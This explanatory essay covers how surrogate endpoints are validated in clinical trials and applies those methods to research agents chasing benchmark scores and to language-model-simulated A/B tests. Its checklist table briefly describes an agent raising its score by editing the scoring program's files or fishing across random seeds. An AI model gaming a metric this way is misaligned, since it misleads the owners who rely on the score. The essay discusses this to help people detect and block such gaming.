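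Prentice used breast cancer screening to show how strict this condition is. Researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. To meet the condition, they would have to define "advanced" broadly enough that the cancers left out almost never kill, but narrowly enough that a woman with advanced cancer has the same risk of dying whether or not she went to screening. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement tends to violate the second.

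Whether the condition holds also depends on which treatments are being studied. In Prentice's example, blood pressure readings may work for comparing two blood pressure drugs but are unlikely to work for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, smoking records could help judge whether an education programme prevents lung cancer, but would be useless for judging whether a pill does.

A valid surrogate must predict the same risk at a given value, however the patient reached that value. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" that many markers would meet this condition. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, which improved participants' blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Someone who lowered their cholesterol to a given level last year may not have the same risk as someone who has been at that level all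 their life.

Few people who have research agents repeatedly try to raise a benchmark score would claim that the score meets this standard. A score of 80 reached after two hundred attempts would have to predict performance on new tasks as well as a score of 80 that another model got on its first try.

The condition is also hard to test. It holds only if treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value have the same outcomes, and a trial can't prove that by failing to find a difference. Small trials often miss real differences, so a poor surrogate is most likely to pass when the data are weakest.

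A deeper problem is that comparing patients with equal surrogate values undoes the randomization. Among untreated patients, those whose blood pressure is still high at the end of a trial are a broad mix, but among treated patients they are the people on whom the drug didn't work, who may be sicker in other ways. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that if something affects both the surrogate and the outcome, sorting patients by the surrogate is not the same as setting it by experiment. So a marker that carries the treatment's whole effect can fail the condition, and one that doesn't can meet it by coincidence. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline, still lists Prentice's criteria first among the statistical approaches but describes them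 as having limited practical use.

### Proportion explained

Even if hardly any marker captures the whole effect of a treatment, a marker may capture part of it. In 1992, Laurence Freedman and colleagues proposed a measure of how much it captures, called the proportion explained. It equals 1 − β_S/β, where β is the treatment's estimated effect on the outcome and β_S is the estimated effect among patients with equal values of the marker. If a drug cuts deaths by 4 percentage points overall and by 1 point among patients with the same marker value, the marker explains 75% of the effect.

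The share of a drug's effect that a marker "explains" can be below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a drug prevents 4 deaths per hundred patients through the marker and causes 2 by poisoning the liver. The total effect is 2 fewer deaths, and the effect at equal marker values is 2 more deaths, so the marker "explains" 200% of the total effect. If the drug causes 6 deaths instead of 2, the total effect is 2 more deaths and the figure is −200%.

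A result of exactly 100% can be more misleading than either. A drug might prevent 4 deaths through the marker and another 2 through an unknown mechanism, but cause 2 through its toxicity. Among patients with equal marker values, the unknown benefit and the toxicity cancel, so the marker appears to account for the drug's whole effect. The next drug in the class may have the same toxicity without the extra benefit.

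The estimate is also very imprecise because it divides by β, which is uncertain. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* notes that the interval around the estimate is wide unless the treatment effect is more than four times its standard error. An effect that just reaches the usual significance level is about twice its standard error, and doubling that ratio takes roughly four times as many patients. A trial that large would usually have shown directly whether the treatment affects survival.

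### Principal stratification

In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed principal stratification to avoid comparing unlike patients. Each patient has two potential marker values, one with the treatment and one without, and the method groups patients who have the same pair. Within a group, treated and untreated patients are comparable because the pair is a fixed trait, like age.

The main requirement is causal necessity, which means that the treatment must not change the outcome in patients whose marker it would not change. A marker fails this requirement if side effects such as liver damage change the outcome in those patients. Researchers can't observe the same patient's marker both with and without the treatment, so they have to use assumptions to infer whose marker the treatment would change.

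A doctor can't see how a treated patient would have done without the treatment, but a research agent's owner can train the same model with and without a code change, from the same random starting point, and test both versions on the same thousand questions. Fixing the starting point doesn't remove all the randomness in training, but a few repeats can show which answers the change affected, which a single average score can't.

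### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a marker can meet the formal criteria then in use and still be misleading about whether a treatment helps or harms. They named this the surrogate paradox. It can arise even when improving the marker causes better outcomes on average. The criteria they examined included Prentice's, principal stratification, and Steffen Lauritzen's "strong surrogate", which requires the treatment's whole effect on the outcome to run through the marker.

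In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele traced the paradox to three sources. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns these into questions to ask about a proposed surrogate.

Might the treatment harm the patient directly, by a route other than the surrogate? Torcetrapib probably did.

A surrogate may track an outcome because a common cause affects both. In the dialysis trial of 1998, that cause may have been general health, which could both raise a patient's haematocrit and prolong the patient's life. For benchmarks, a similar common cause is computing power. Models trained with more of it score higher on the benchmark and are better at most other things, so the benchmark predicts quality very well across existing models. An agent that raises the score on a fixed computing budget hasn't changed the common cause, so the model may not have improved at anything else.

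And might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate matters? This one is the least intuitive, because it can happen with no side effect and with a marker that really does improve the outcome on average. Take a treatment that acts on two equal halves of a population:

| | First half | Second half | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in the marker due to treatment | +2 | 0 | +1 |
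| Change in the outcome per unit of marker | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Change in the outcome due to treatment | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The treatment lowers the outcome by 1 on average, even though it raises the marker by an average of 1 and a one-unit increase in the marker improves the outcome by an average of 1. Multiplying those two averages gives a predicted gain of 1. The prediction is wrong because the treatment raises the marker only in people whose outcomes get worse when the marker rises.

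The general rule, when each person's outcome changes in proportion to the marker, is

average effect on outcome = (average effect on marker) × (average worth of a unit) + covariance of the two.

Here the covariance is −2, so the average effect on the outcome is 1 × 1 − 2 = −1. The covariance is zero if the treatment changes everyone's marker equally, or if a one-unit change in the marker has the same effect on everyone's outcome. Otherwise it can have either sign, and the two averages don't determine which. The marker in this example is a strong surrogate, because the treatment affects the outcome only through it. It also satisfies causal necessity, because in the second half, where the treatment doesn't change the marker, it doesn't change the outcome either.

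The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. Suppose each extra paragraph makes answers to easy questions worse but answers to hard questions much better, so that users prefer longer answers on average. An agent then rewrites the chatbot's instructions, which adds two paragraphs to the answers to easy questions and leaves the answers to hard ones unchanged. Average length rises, but the answers get worse overall because only the answers to easy questions grew.

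Chen, Geng and Jia gave an example modeled on heart rhythm drugs, using invented probabilities. The numbers appear in Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*. The example has two kinds of patient, who differ in a trait that the researchers can't see.

| | 70% of patients | 30% of patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular rhythm without the drug | 2% | 98% |
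| Regular rhythm with the drug | 99% | 79% |
| Survival if rhythm is irregular | 98% | 0% |
| Survival if rhythm is regular | 99% | 98% |

In most patients the drug works very well at producing a regular rhythm, but this hardly matters because they survive either way. In the rest, an irregular rhythm is fatal, and the drug sometimes causes one. Over the whole population, the drug raises the share with a regular rhythm from 31% to 93% but lowers survival from 97.4% to 92.5%.

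A treatment can avoid the surrogate paradox on average and still harm many people. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) constructed a case in which the treatment worsens nobody's marker and a better marker harms nobody. Prentice's key condition holds exactly: whether or not they are treated, 50% of people with a bad marker and 75% of people with a good one have good outcomes. Yet the treatment harms 23.5% of the people who take it and helps slightly more, so the rate of good outcomes rises by 3 percentage points. The researchers compare this to warfarin, which prevents strokes but causes serious bleeding in some patients.

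### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Three conditions together are enough to guarantee that a treatment with a good effect on the marker does not worsen the outcome on average. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) states a version of them:

- Higher values of the marker go with better outcomes.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the marker upward. For any threshold, at least as many treated as untreated patients exceed it.
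- Among patients with the same marker value, the treated do at least as well as the untreated.

The proof takes two steps. Let μ₁(s) be the average outcome of treated patients with marker value s, and μ₀(s) that of untreated patients. Let S₁ and S₀ be the marker values in the two groups. The treatment's effect on the outcome is then

E[μ₁(S₁)] − E[μ₀(S₀)] = {E[μ₁(S₁)] − E[μ₀(S₁)]} + {E[μ₀(S₁)] − E[μ₀(S₀)]}.

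The term in the first pair of braces compares treated and untreated patients with the same marker value, so it can't be negative if treated patients do at least as well at every value. The term in the second pair changes only the marker values and keeps the relation between marker and outcome fixed. It can't be negative if treatment shifts marker values upward throughout their distribution and higher values go with better outcomes.

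The whole distribution should shift, not just the average. Suppose a treatment raises the marker by 20 units in a tenth of patients, who were already well above the healthy level, and lowers it by 1 unit in everyone else. The average rises by 1.1 units, but most patients are worse off. Similarly, an average over many benchmark tasks can rise because of a large gain on a few tasks that the model could already do well enough, even if its performance drops slightly on the rest.

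In the example of the two halves, treated and untreated patients with the same marker value have different average outcomes, which data would reveal. Suppose untreated marker values in both halves are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the outcome is the marker value times what a unit is worth in that patient's half. Untreated patients with a marker value of 2 come equally from both halves and have an average outcome of +2. Treated patients with the same value come mostly from the half that the treatment moved and average about −1. In the formula, the second pair of braces equals the +1 that the marker predicts, and the first equals −2.

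But seeing this requires measuring the outcome in both groups, which the surrogate was meant to avoid. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) note that all three conditions can be tested in an earlier study that measured both the marker and the outcome, but a new study that measures only the marker can test only whether the marker's distribution shifted upward. The guarantee carries over to the new study only if the relation between marker and outcome is the same in both, which they consider unlikely. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so a violation doesn't show that the treatment is harmful.

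One proposed method estimates how much the relation between the marker and the outcome would have to change in the new study before the treatment turned harmful. It generates many possible relations close to the one in the earlier study, applies each to the new marker values, and counts how often the predicted effect on the outcome is negative. If slight changes reverse the sign, the surrogate offers little protection. Someone must still judge how far the relation could plausibly have moved, because that can't be determined from the data.

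Each change an agent tries corresponds to a new study that measures only the marker. The earlier study corresponds to whatever comparison persuaded people to adopt the benchmark, and it usually involved changes that humans made for reasons other than raising the score.

Yin and colleagues propose a less demanding method. They assume that the treatment works only through the surrogate and that both surrogate and outcome are yes-or-no measures, but they allow for hidden common causes. They calculate the best and worst possible effects of the treatment from data a researcher might have, namely results for untreated patients from an earlier study, surrogate measurements from the new trial, and an outside estimate of how much the surrogate affects the outcome. Knowing that the surrogate's effect is positive is never enough to rule out harm, because the effect must also exceed a threshold. In the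 heart rhythm example, the threshold is 0.372 and the surrogate's effect is 0.301, so the condition correctly does not rule out harm.

They applied this to blood pressure, using a trial that compared intensive with standard treatment in 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes. After a year, average systolic pressure was 119 with intensive treatment and 134 with standard treatment. They estimated that having normal blood pressure raises the chance of surviving ten years by 0.0135, far below the threshold of 0.688. The data were consistent with anything from a 33-point fall in survival to a 17-point rise. The estimate rests on rough assumptions, but no reasonable correction would bring it up to the threshold. Doctors trust blood pressure because of trials that counted strokes and heart attacks, not because anyone had excluded the paradox from a single dataset.

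| Condition | What it takes to test it |
| --- | --- |
| The marker's whole distribution shifts upward | The marker alone, in the new trial |
| Higher marker values go with better outcomes | Marker and outcome in an earlier trial |
| At equal marker values, treated patients do no worse | Marker and outcome in both groups of an earlier trial |
| The marker's effect on the outcome exceeds Yin and colleagues' threshold | The marker in the new trial, earlier untreated patients, and an outside estimate of the effect |
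| The relation between marker and outcome is the same in the new trial | The outcome in the new trial |
| The treatment acts only through the marker | No trial of the treatment alone; it takes knowledge of the mechanism |
| Nothing hidden affects both marker and outcome | Cannot be tested while it stays hidden |

### A checklist for an agent's metric

The ways an agent's actions can affect its score are easier to list than the ways a drug can affect a surrogate endpoint in the human body, because people wrote the code. The list should start from what the agent can do, because people who start from the metric tend to think only of legitimate ways to raise it.

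1. Write down everything the agent can change: files, settings, data, computing time, and which runs it reports.
2. For each action, write down how it is supposed to raise the score, and why that would also improve the true outcome.
3. Look for any other way that the same action could raise the score.
4. Ask what else the action does that the score would not register, such as making the model slower or less safe. These are the candidates for side-effect measures, quantities that people track to catch harm the proxy misses.
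5. Ask which cases the action improves, and whether they are the cases in which a higher score is worth something.

Take an agent that trains small language models for five minutes at a time, as Karpathy's script does. Suppose its score is the average error in predicting a fixed sample of text, and the true outcome is a training method that also works for large models and long runs. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads.)

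| Action | Intended route | Another route to a better score | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the learning rate | The model learns more from each example | Fast early progress that a longer run would not keep | Train the old and new versions for much longer |
| Shrink the model | Less wasted computation | More training steps fit into five minutes on this one processor | Repeat with other time limits and hardware |
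| Choose different training text | Better text teaches more | The new text overlaps with the scoring sample | Search for shared passages |
| Cut text into shorter tokens | The model handles rare words better | Shorter pieces are easier to guess, so error per token falls | Measure error per character |
| Skip examples that cause a crash | The run finishes | The average leaves out the hardest cases | Count a skipped example as a failure |
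| Change the random seed | None | Luck | Use several fixed seeds |
| Edit a file that the scoring program loads | None | The program computes the score differently | Rescore with a clean copy |

An agent has no good reason to change the seed or the scoring files, and its owner can block those actions. The other actions are ordinary research. A higher learning rate may be a real improvement, an artifact of the five-minute limit, or some of each, and the score is the same in all three cases.

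## Testing the proxy against past interventions

A causal diagram can show that a higher learning rate might raise a five-minute score without improving a longer run, but finding out how often this happens takes a record of past changes. With the short-run score and long-run result for forty earlier changes, for example, researchers can check whether the changes that raised the score most also improved the long-run result most. Medical statisticians run the same check on past trials, and it has become an accepted way to validate a surrogate when enough trials exist.

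### Individual-level and trial-level association

The *individual-level association* is how well the proxy predicts the true outcome across patients. The *trial-level association* is how well a treatment's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the true outcome, across many treatments. Researchers can estimate the individual-level association from any group of patients, but estimating the trial-level association requires a collection of randomized trials that measured both the proxy and the true outcome, because each trial provides only one data point.

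Even a perfect individual-level association between a marker and survival does not guarantee that a treatment that raises the marker will prolong life. Suppose that untreated patients survive for exactly as many years as their marker value, and treated patients survive for exactly three years less than their marker value. The correlation is perfect within each group, but a treatment that raises the marker by 1 shortens life by 2 years.

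Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour. If no cancer remains in the tissue that the surgeon removes, doctors call it a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). But how much a drug increased complete responses was almost no help in predicting how much it reduced these events. Across trials, the first effect accounted for 3% of the variation in the second (trial-level R² 0.03, 95% interval 0 to 0.25).

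Critics objected that there were only 12 trials, that the treatments were very different and that the analysis mixed several types of breast cancer. Some also argued that the individual-level association alone was enough to make complete response a surrogate, which is the mistake the two-level method is meant to prevent. The US regulator accepts complete response for early approval but wants evidence of long-term benefit before full approval.

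Such a gap can arise because the treatment affects survival by another route or because general health improves both the marker and survival, as in the causal diagrams. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* adds that doctors act on the marker. Patients without a complete response often get more aggressive treatment after surgery, so the group with fewer complete responses receives more of it. If the extra treatment works, the difference in survival disappears even if the marker matters.

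Software teams do something similar when they give extra testing to releases that score badly. Low scores then look harmless in the record of past releases because people fixed the problems that caused them. An agent that works without those people can't count on the same fixes.

### The regression across trials

The standard method comes from Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. It has two stages. The first estimates two effects within each trial i, where Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, S is the surrogate and Y is the true outcome:

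S = (average for untreated patients in trial i) + α_i Z + error

Y = (average for untreated patients in trial i) + β_i Z + error

α_i is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i, and β_i is its effect on the true outcome. The squared correlation between the two errors is the individual-level R². It measures whether patients who do unusually well on the surrogate, for their trial and treatment group, also do unusually well on the true outcome.

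The second stage fits a line through the trials:

β_i = a + b α_i + e_i

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that this line accounts for. A fuller version also uses the average surrogate value among untreated patients as a predictor. For a new trial with only surrogate data, the predicted effect on the true outcome is a + b α, and the spread of the residuals e shows how far off the prediction may be.

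A proxy with an R² rated as good can still predict true effects imprecisely. The standard deviation of the leftover terms is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the true effects, so an R² of 0.5 leaves 71% of the original spread, and an R² of 0.9 leaves about a third. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a re-analysis of lung cancer trials, classed values above 0.5 as good, above 0.75 as very good and above 0.9 as excellent.

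Buyse and colleagues tried the method on four ovarian cancer trials with 1,194 patients, all of which tested the addition of a third chemotherapy drug to two others. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed. Four points are too few for a regression, so in the two larger trials they treated each hospital as a small trial of its own, which gave them 50 units. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89. (On the two larger trials, the proportion explained came out at 134%.)

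They also predicted the results of the two smaller trials from the larger ones. In one of them, the extra drug raised the logarithm of time to progression by 0.25. The model predicted a rise of 0.17 in the logarithm of survival, and the actual rise was 0.14. The prediction was close, but the standard errors were about as large as the effects. The surrogate would also have saved little time, since most patients died within a year of progression. Because all 50 units compared the same two treatments, the high R² is not evidence about any other drug.

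Buyse and colleagues' other example is a trial in age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys vision. The proxy was the change in eyesight after 6 months, and the true outcome was the change on the same eye test after 12. The individual-level R² was 0.48 and the trial-level R² was 0.69, which they considered too low to rely on. Using a five-minute training run to predict the result of a long one is the same kind of shortcut, and measuring both runs with the same metric does not guarantee that it works.

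### The surrogate threshold effect

The regression also gives the *surrogate threshold effect*, which is the smallest effect on the proxy that predicts a benefit in the true outcome with a stated level of confidence, usually 95%.

Suppose the predicted true effect is half the proxy effect, and the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% interval for the true effect is then 0.5 × (proxy effect) ± 1.96 × 0.2. Its lower end is above zero only if the proxy effect exceeds 0.392 / 0.5, or about 0.78.

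| Effect on the proxy | Predicted true effect | 95% interval | Chance that the true effect is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.34 to 0.44 | 40% |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.19 to 0.59 | 16% |
| 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.00 to 0.78 | 2.5% |
| 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.21 to 0.99 | 0.1% |

This calculation treats the proxy effect as known exactly. If the new experiment measures it with a standard error of 0.2, the standard deviation of the prediction rises to √(0.2² + 0.1²), about 0.22, and the threshold rises to 0.88. Uncertainty about the slope, which is large when there are few past trials, raises the threshold further. A bigger experiment can lower it towards 0.78 but no further, because the rest of the error comes from the proxy itself. If no past intervention moved the proxy by at least 0.78, the proxy is useless for decisions, even if its R² is high.

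An agent that keeps every change that raises the proxy ignores this threshold. In the example, a change that raises the proxy by 0.1 is only slightly more likely to help than to harm. If their errors are independent, ten such changes have a combined predicted true effect of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.63, and a 21% chance of net harm. A single change that raises the proxy by 1.0 has the same predicted effect but only a 0.6% chance of harm. The estimates for small changes are probably too pessimistic, since small changes tend to have small side effects, but measuring how small requires including such changes in the record.

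### Baker's five criteria

The biostatistician Stuart Baker proposed five criteria for relying on a surrogate in a new trial. The first two are statistical and use a regression across past trials. The regression line is forced through zero, so no effect on the surrogate predicts no effect on the outcome, and it doesn't matter which of two treatments counts as the control. The other three require judgment about the new trial. The right-hand column adapts them to research agents.

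| Criterion | In a clinical trial | For an agent's metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable sample size multiplier | Estimating the true effect through the surrogate takes more patients than measuring it directly with the same precision. The time saved must be worth the extra patients. | The proxy must still be cheaper after enough repeated runs to make up for its error. |
| Prediction separation score above 1 | The predictions for the weakest and strongest past treatments must lie further apart than the width of the prediction band. | The record must include changes with clearly different effects, and the proxy must separate them. |
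| Similar mechanism | The new treatment works in much the same way as the past ones. | The agent makes the kinds of change that are in the record. |
| Similar later treatment | Doctors respond to the surrogate as they did in the past trials. | People check and repair the results as they did before. |
| Low risk of late harm | Serious side effects are unlikely to appear after the surrogate has been measured. | Faults are unlikely to appear only in longer runs or after release. |

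The multiplier is consistent with the usual reason for using surrogates, which is that they need fewer patients. Fewer patients are enough to show that a drug changes the surrogate, but precisely estimating the drug's effect on survival from that result takes more, because the prediction adds its own error. In one invented set of six trials, the multiplier is 1.61 and the separation score is 1.18, which narrowly passes.

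In the threshold example, the prediction band is 0.78 wide and the slope is 0.5. To pass the separation test, past interventions would need proxy effects that differ by more than 1.57, twice the surrogate threshold effect, so a record of only minor tweaks can't pass, however many it includes.

### Progression-free survival in colorectal and breast cancer

Progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, has passed this kind of test in some settings and failed it in others. In advanced colorectal cancer, an analysis of 10 trials with 1,744 patients found a trial-level R² of 0.98, but a more recent analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients found 0.46 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.68). Knowing a drug's effect on progression-free survival would narrow the likely range of its effect on overall survival by about 86% if the first estimate is right, but only about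 27% if the second is.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* links the drop to better treatment after progression. When doctors had few effective treatments left, delaying progression also delayed death, but later drugs weakened that connection. Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships*, point instead to the drugs being tested. The strong early result came from trials of chemotherapy alone, and the association was weaker once researchers included drugs aimed at specific molecules. Both explanations may be right, and under either one, data from the first ten trials could not have revealed the change.

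Progression-free survival is just as tempting an endpoint in breast cancer that has spread, because a trial that used it could finish far sooner. *Value of Adaptive Trials and Surrogate Endpoints for Clinical Decision-Making* cites a study in which median progression-free survival was 7.1 months and median survival was 21.6 months. But most of that survival time comes after progression, when other treatments can affect it. The disappointing result with bevacizumab concerns only one drug, but progression-free survival has also failed as a surrogate in most of the advanced solid tumours where researchers have tested it with individual patient data.

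A very similar endpoint, disease-free survival, does work in early HER2-positive breast cancer, in which the cells carry too much of a growth receptor. It measures the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Across eight trials of drugs against the receptor, with 21,480 patients, its trial-level R² was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00), though only after the analysts excluded one outlying trial. It also saves a lot of time, because a fifth of patients have relapsed or died after about 6 years, while it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die.

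Whether progression-free survival is a valid surrogate depends on the cancer, its stage, the drugs and what doctors do after progression. Claims about a benchmark's validity should be equally specific. If a benchmark has predicted the results of past changes to training data, there is some reason to trust it for new changes of that kind.

### Few trials, noisy estimates and one class of drug

With few trials, the full model may not produce an answer. Buyse and colleagues simulated sets of trials whose effects differed little from one another, and the fitting procedure worked in 98% of runs with fifty trials but only 44% with ten. Simpler regressions always produce an answer, which may be worse than no answer when there are too few trials to support it.

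Noise can make a worthless proxy look excellent. In *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) simulated sets of ten screening trials, each with 20,000 people per group, in which screening had no effect on late-stage cancers or deaths. A regression that ignored the uncertainty of each trial's results still found a significant association between the estimated effects on late-stage cancers and on deaths in 94% of the sets.

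The reason is that late-stage cancers kill more often than early ones. If one group happens to have fewer late-stage cancers, it will usually have fewer deaths as well. The estimates for both effects are then off in the same direction, and the ten trials line up along a slope that reflects nothing but luck. In general,

covariance of the estimated effects = covariance of the true effects + covariance of the errors.

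If the true effects on the proxy and the outcome are unrelated, but the errors in estimating them have a correlation of 0.8 and vary as much as the true effects, the estimated effects will have a correlation of 0.4. Larger trials reduce this spurious correlation by shrinking the errors. In another of Long and colleagues' simulations, where the true effects varied but were unrelated, false findings fell from 17% to 7% when the groups grew from 20,000 people to 100,000. Giving larger trials more weight doesn't solve the problem.

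An earlier analysis of four ovarian cancer screening trials reported a correlation of 0.99 between the effects of screening on late-stage cancer and its effects on deaths. Long and colleagues show that the results of two of these trials are compatible with no effect on either outcome, and those of a third with no effect on deaths. The fourth trial recorded only 27 cancer deaths.

The remedy is a regression model that accounts for the uncertainty in each trial's two effect estimates, including the correlation between their errors. Published trial reports often omit the figures needed to calculate that correlation. Buyse and colleagues had individual patient data, which let them fit such a model to their ovarian cancer trials. The R² rose only from 0.94 to 0.95, but its standard error rose from 0.017 to 0.098.

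In software experiments, an easier solution is to measure the proxy effect and the true effect on different users or different training runs, so that a lucky random seed can't improve both. The remaining noise tends to make a good proxy look weaker than it is, which is safer than making it look stronger.

If all the trials tested one class of drug, as in the early colorectal analysis, the regression may fit well but fail for the next class. Analysing each class separately leaves too few trials in each. Papanikos and colleagues propose a compromise in which each class has its own slope but the slopes are assumed to be similar. This pulls the estimate for a class with little data towards the average, which is a mistake if that class really is different. A second version of the model therefore estimates from the data how much each class should borrow from the others. To check the predictions,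 they leave out one trial's true outcome at a time, predict it from the other trials, and see whether the actual result falls inside the predicted interval.

### Language models in place of people

Online companies have far more past experiments than medicine does because they routinely run A/B tests, randomized trials that show different versions of a page or product to different users. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) cites a Netflix evaluation of 200 tests, covering 1,098 versions, that compared predictions from the first 14 days with results after 63 days. The two agreed 95% of the time, but the precision of launch decisions was 79%, meaning that about one in five launches favored by the early data did not hold up later.

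In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), who work at Spotify, apply surrogate theory to a more radical shortcut. Instead of showing two versions to people, a company asks a language model how people would respond and treats the answers as data. They examine when this correctly estimates the effect on humans.

Let S be the model's prediction, Y the person's actual response, Z the version shown and X whatever the company knew about the person beforehand. Two conditions are enough:

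- Surrogacy: for people with the same X and S, the version shown tells nothing more about Y. This is Prentice's key condition with X added.
- Comparability: the relation between Y and the pair X and S is the same in the new experiment as in the past human data, and the past data cover the values that come up in the new one.

The company can then use past experiments on people to learn people's average response for each combination of X and S. It applies this calibration to the model's predictions for both versions in the new experiment, and the difference between the two averages is the estimated effect on people. The raw predictions can be badly wrong and still be a good surrogate. For example, if a model always predicts twice as many clicks as people make, the calibration halves its predictions.

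Persson and colleagues tested this on headline experiments that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. They selected 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't, and had GPT-4o mini predict the click rate of each headline ten times. Among real visitors, question headlines lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points.

| Source of the estimate | Effect on click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
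| --- | --- | --- |
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Calibration with a straight line | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibration with boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Calibration with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The last two are flexible machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees. The paper describes these methods as closing the gap, which is true in that chance could explain what remains. But their estimates still recover only about two thirds of the effect. The gap became statistically insignificant partly because it shrank by up to half and partly because the calibrated estimates are noisier.

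Some of the shortfall comes from randomness in the model's answers. Noise in a predictor multiplies the slope of a fitted line by V / (V + N/K), where V is the variance of the real signal, N is the variance of the noise in one answer, and K is the number of answers averaged. If V and N are equal, the slope is half its true value with one answer and 91% of it with ten. Averaging an agent's score over several random seeds helps for the same reason.

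*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) suggests that language models don't always understate effects by a similar amount. In an experiment on how people judge the accuracy of political headlines, some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects.

Persson and colleagues also provide a falsification test for surrogacy. They fit the calibration on some of the past experiments, apply it to others, and check whether the average error is zero. The straight-line calibration failed, with an average error 3.8 standard errors from zero. The random forest and the boosted trees passed, at 1.6 and 1.4 standard errors. A failure can mean that surrogacy is false or that the calibration has the wrong shape, and here the shape seems to be the cause. A calibration could pass and still get the difference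 between two headlines wrong, because the test, as Persson and colleagues applied it, checks the overall level of the click rate.

They also derive a limit on the error when the old and new data overlap only partly. For the Upworthy data, split into an early and a late period, the limit is about 3.3. This is uninformative, because click rates lie between 0 and 1 and so two estimates of an effect cannot differ by more than 2. The actual error was at most 0.00013, so the calibration carried over from the early period to the late one much better than the theory guaranteed.

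### Proxies that mislead in some groups of users

A proxy can be right on average and wrong for particular groups. Amudala gives the example of a video service where longer watch times may be a good sign for new users but a sign of fatigue in heavy users, who then leave. *PROXIMA* scores a proxy on three things: how well its effects correlate with long-term effects across experiments, how often the two have the same sign, and how many user segments are "fragile". The score is

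0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F),

where C is the correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, D is the share of experiments with matching signs, and F is the share of fragile segments.

In an advertising dataset with 14 million observations, site visits served as the proxy for purchases. The effects on visits and purchases had the same sign in all 50 experiments, and 13% of the segments were fragile. In a video dataset with about 7,000 users, the signs matched in 97% of 30 experiments, but 68% of the segments were fragile. The video proxy usually had the correct sign overall but the wrong sign in most segments, presumably because a few segments with large effects dominated the average.

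These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The 50 advertising experiments are random slices of a single trial of one treatment, so 50 matching signs are closer to one success than to 50. The true effect is the same in every slice, so the correlation of 0.42 across slices can only reflect chance differences that affect both the proxy and the outcome, as in Long and colleagues' simulation. The video experiments are also simulations, and Amudala acknowledges that such experiments lack the variety of real ones. On each dataset, choosing by correlation alone led to the same proxy.

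The definition of a fragile segment is also odd. A segment counts as fragile if the proxy's effect there has the opposite sign from the long-term effect on all users. If a change helps most people but harms heavy users, and the proxy correctly falls among heavy users, the method marks that segment as fragile. Comparing the proxy with the long-term outcome within the same segment would avoid this. That comparison needs enough data in each segment and a correction for the number of segments, because some signs will differ by chance.

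### New kinds of intervention

Past data cannot validate a proxy for a new kind of intervention. Surrogacy and comparability are claims about how the new treatment will work, and past treatments are evidence for those claims only as far as they resemble the new one. This is why the statin trials were a poor guide to torcetrapib. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* notes that simulated users are therefore least trustworthy for the new products where they would save the most effort. Headlines are close to an ideal case for a language model because they are short texts with a yes-or-no response, while layouts, prices and algorithms are harder.

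Persson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation. They calibrated on two old treatments, then introduced a new one that affected people in a way the predictions didn't capture. The estimate missed the new treatment's true effect of 0.72 by 0.14. This demonstration is less clear than it seems, because the error for the old treatments was 0.12 on a true effect of only 0.30.

The owner of a metric can measure how badly the proxy has failed on unfamiliar kinds of change by fitting it to past changes with one whole kind left out at a time. Suppose six changes to a model's design and training data raised its short-run score by 1 to 3 points and its long-run score by about half as much. A line fitted to these six never misses by more than 0.15 points. Suppose three changes to the learning rate also raised the short-run score by 1 to 3 points, but lowered the long-run score by 0.2,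 0.5 and 0.7 points. The line predicts a long-run gain for all three. Leaving out single changes at random would make the failure look smaller, because the other learning-rate changes would still be in the data used to fit the line.

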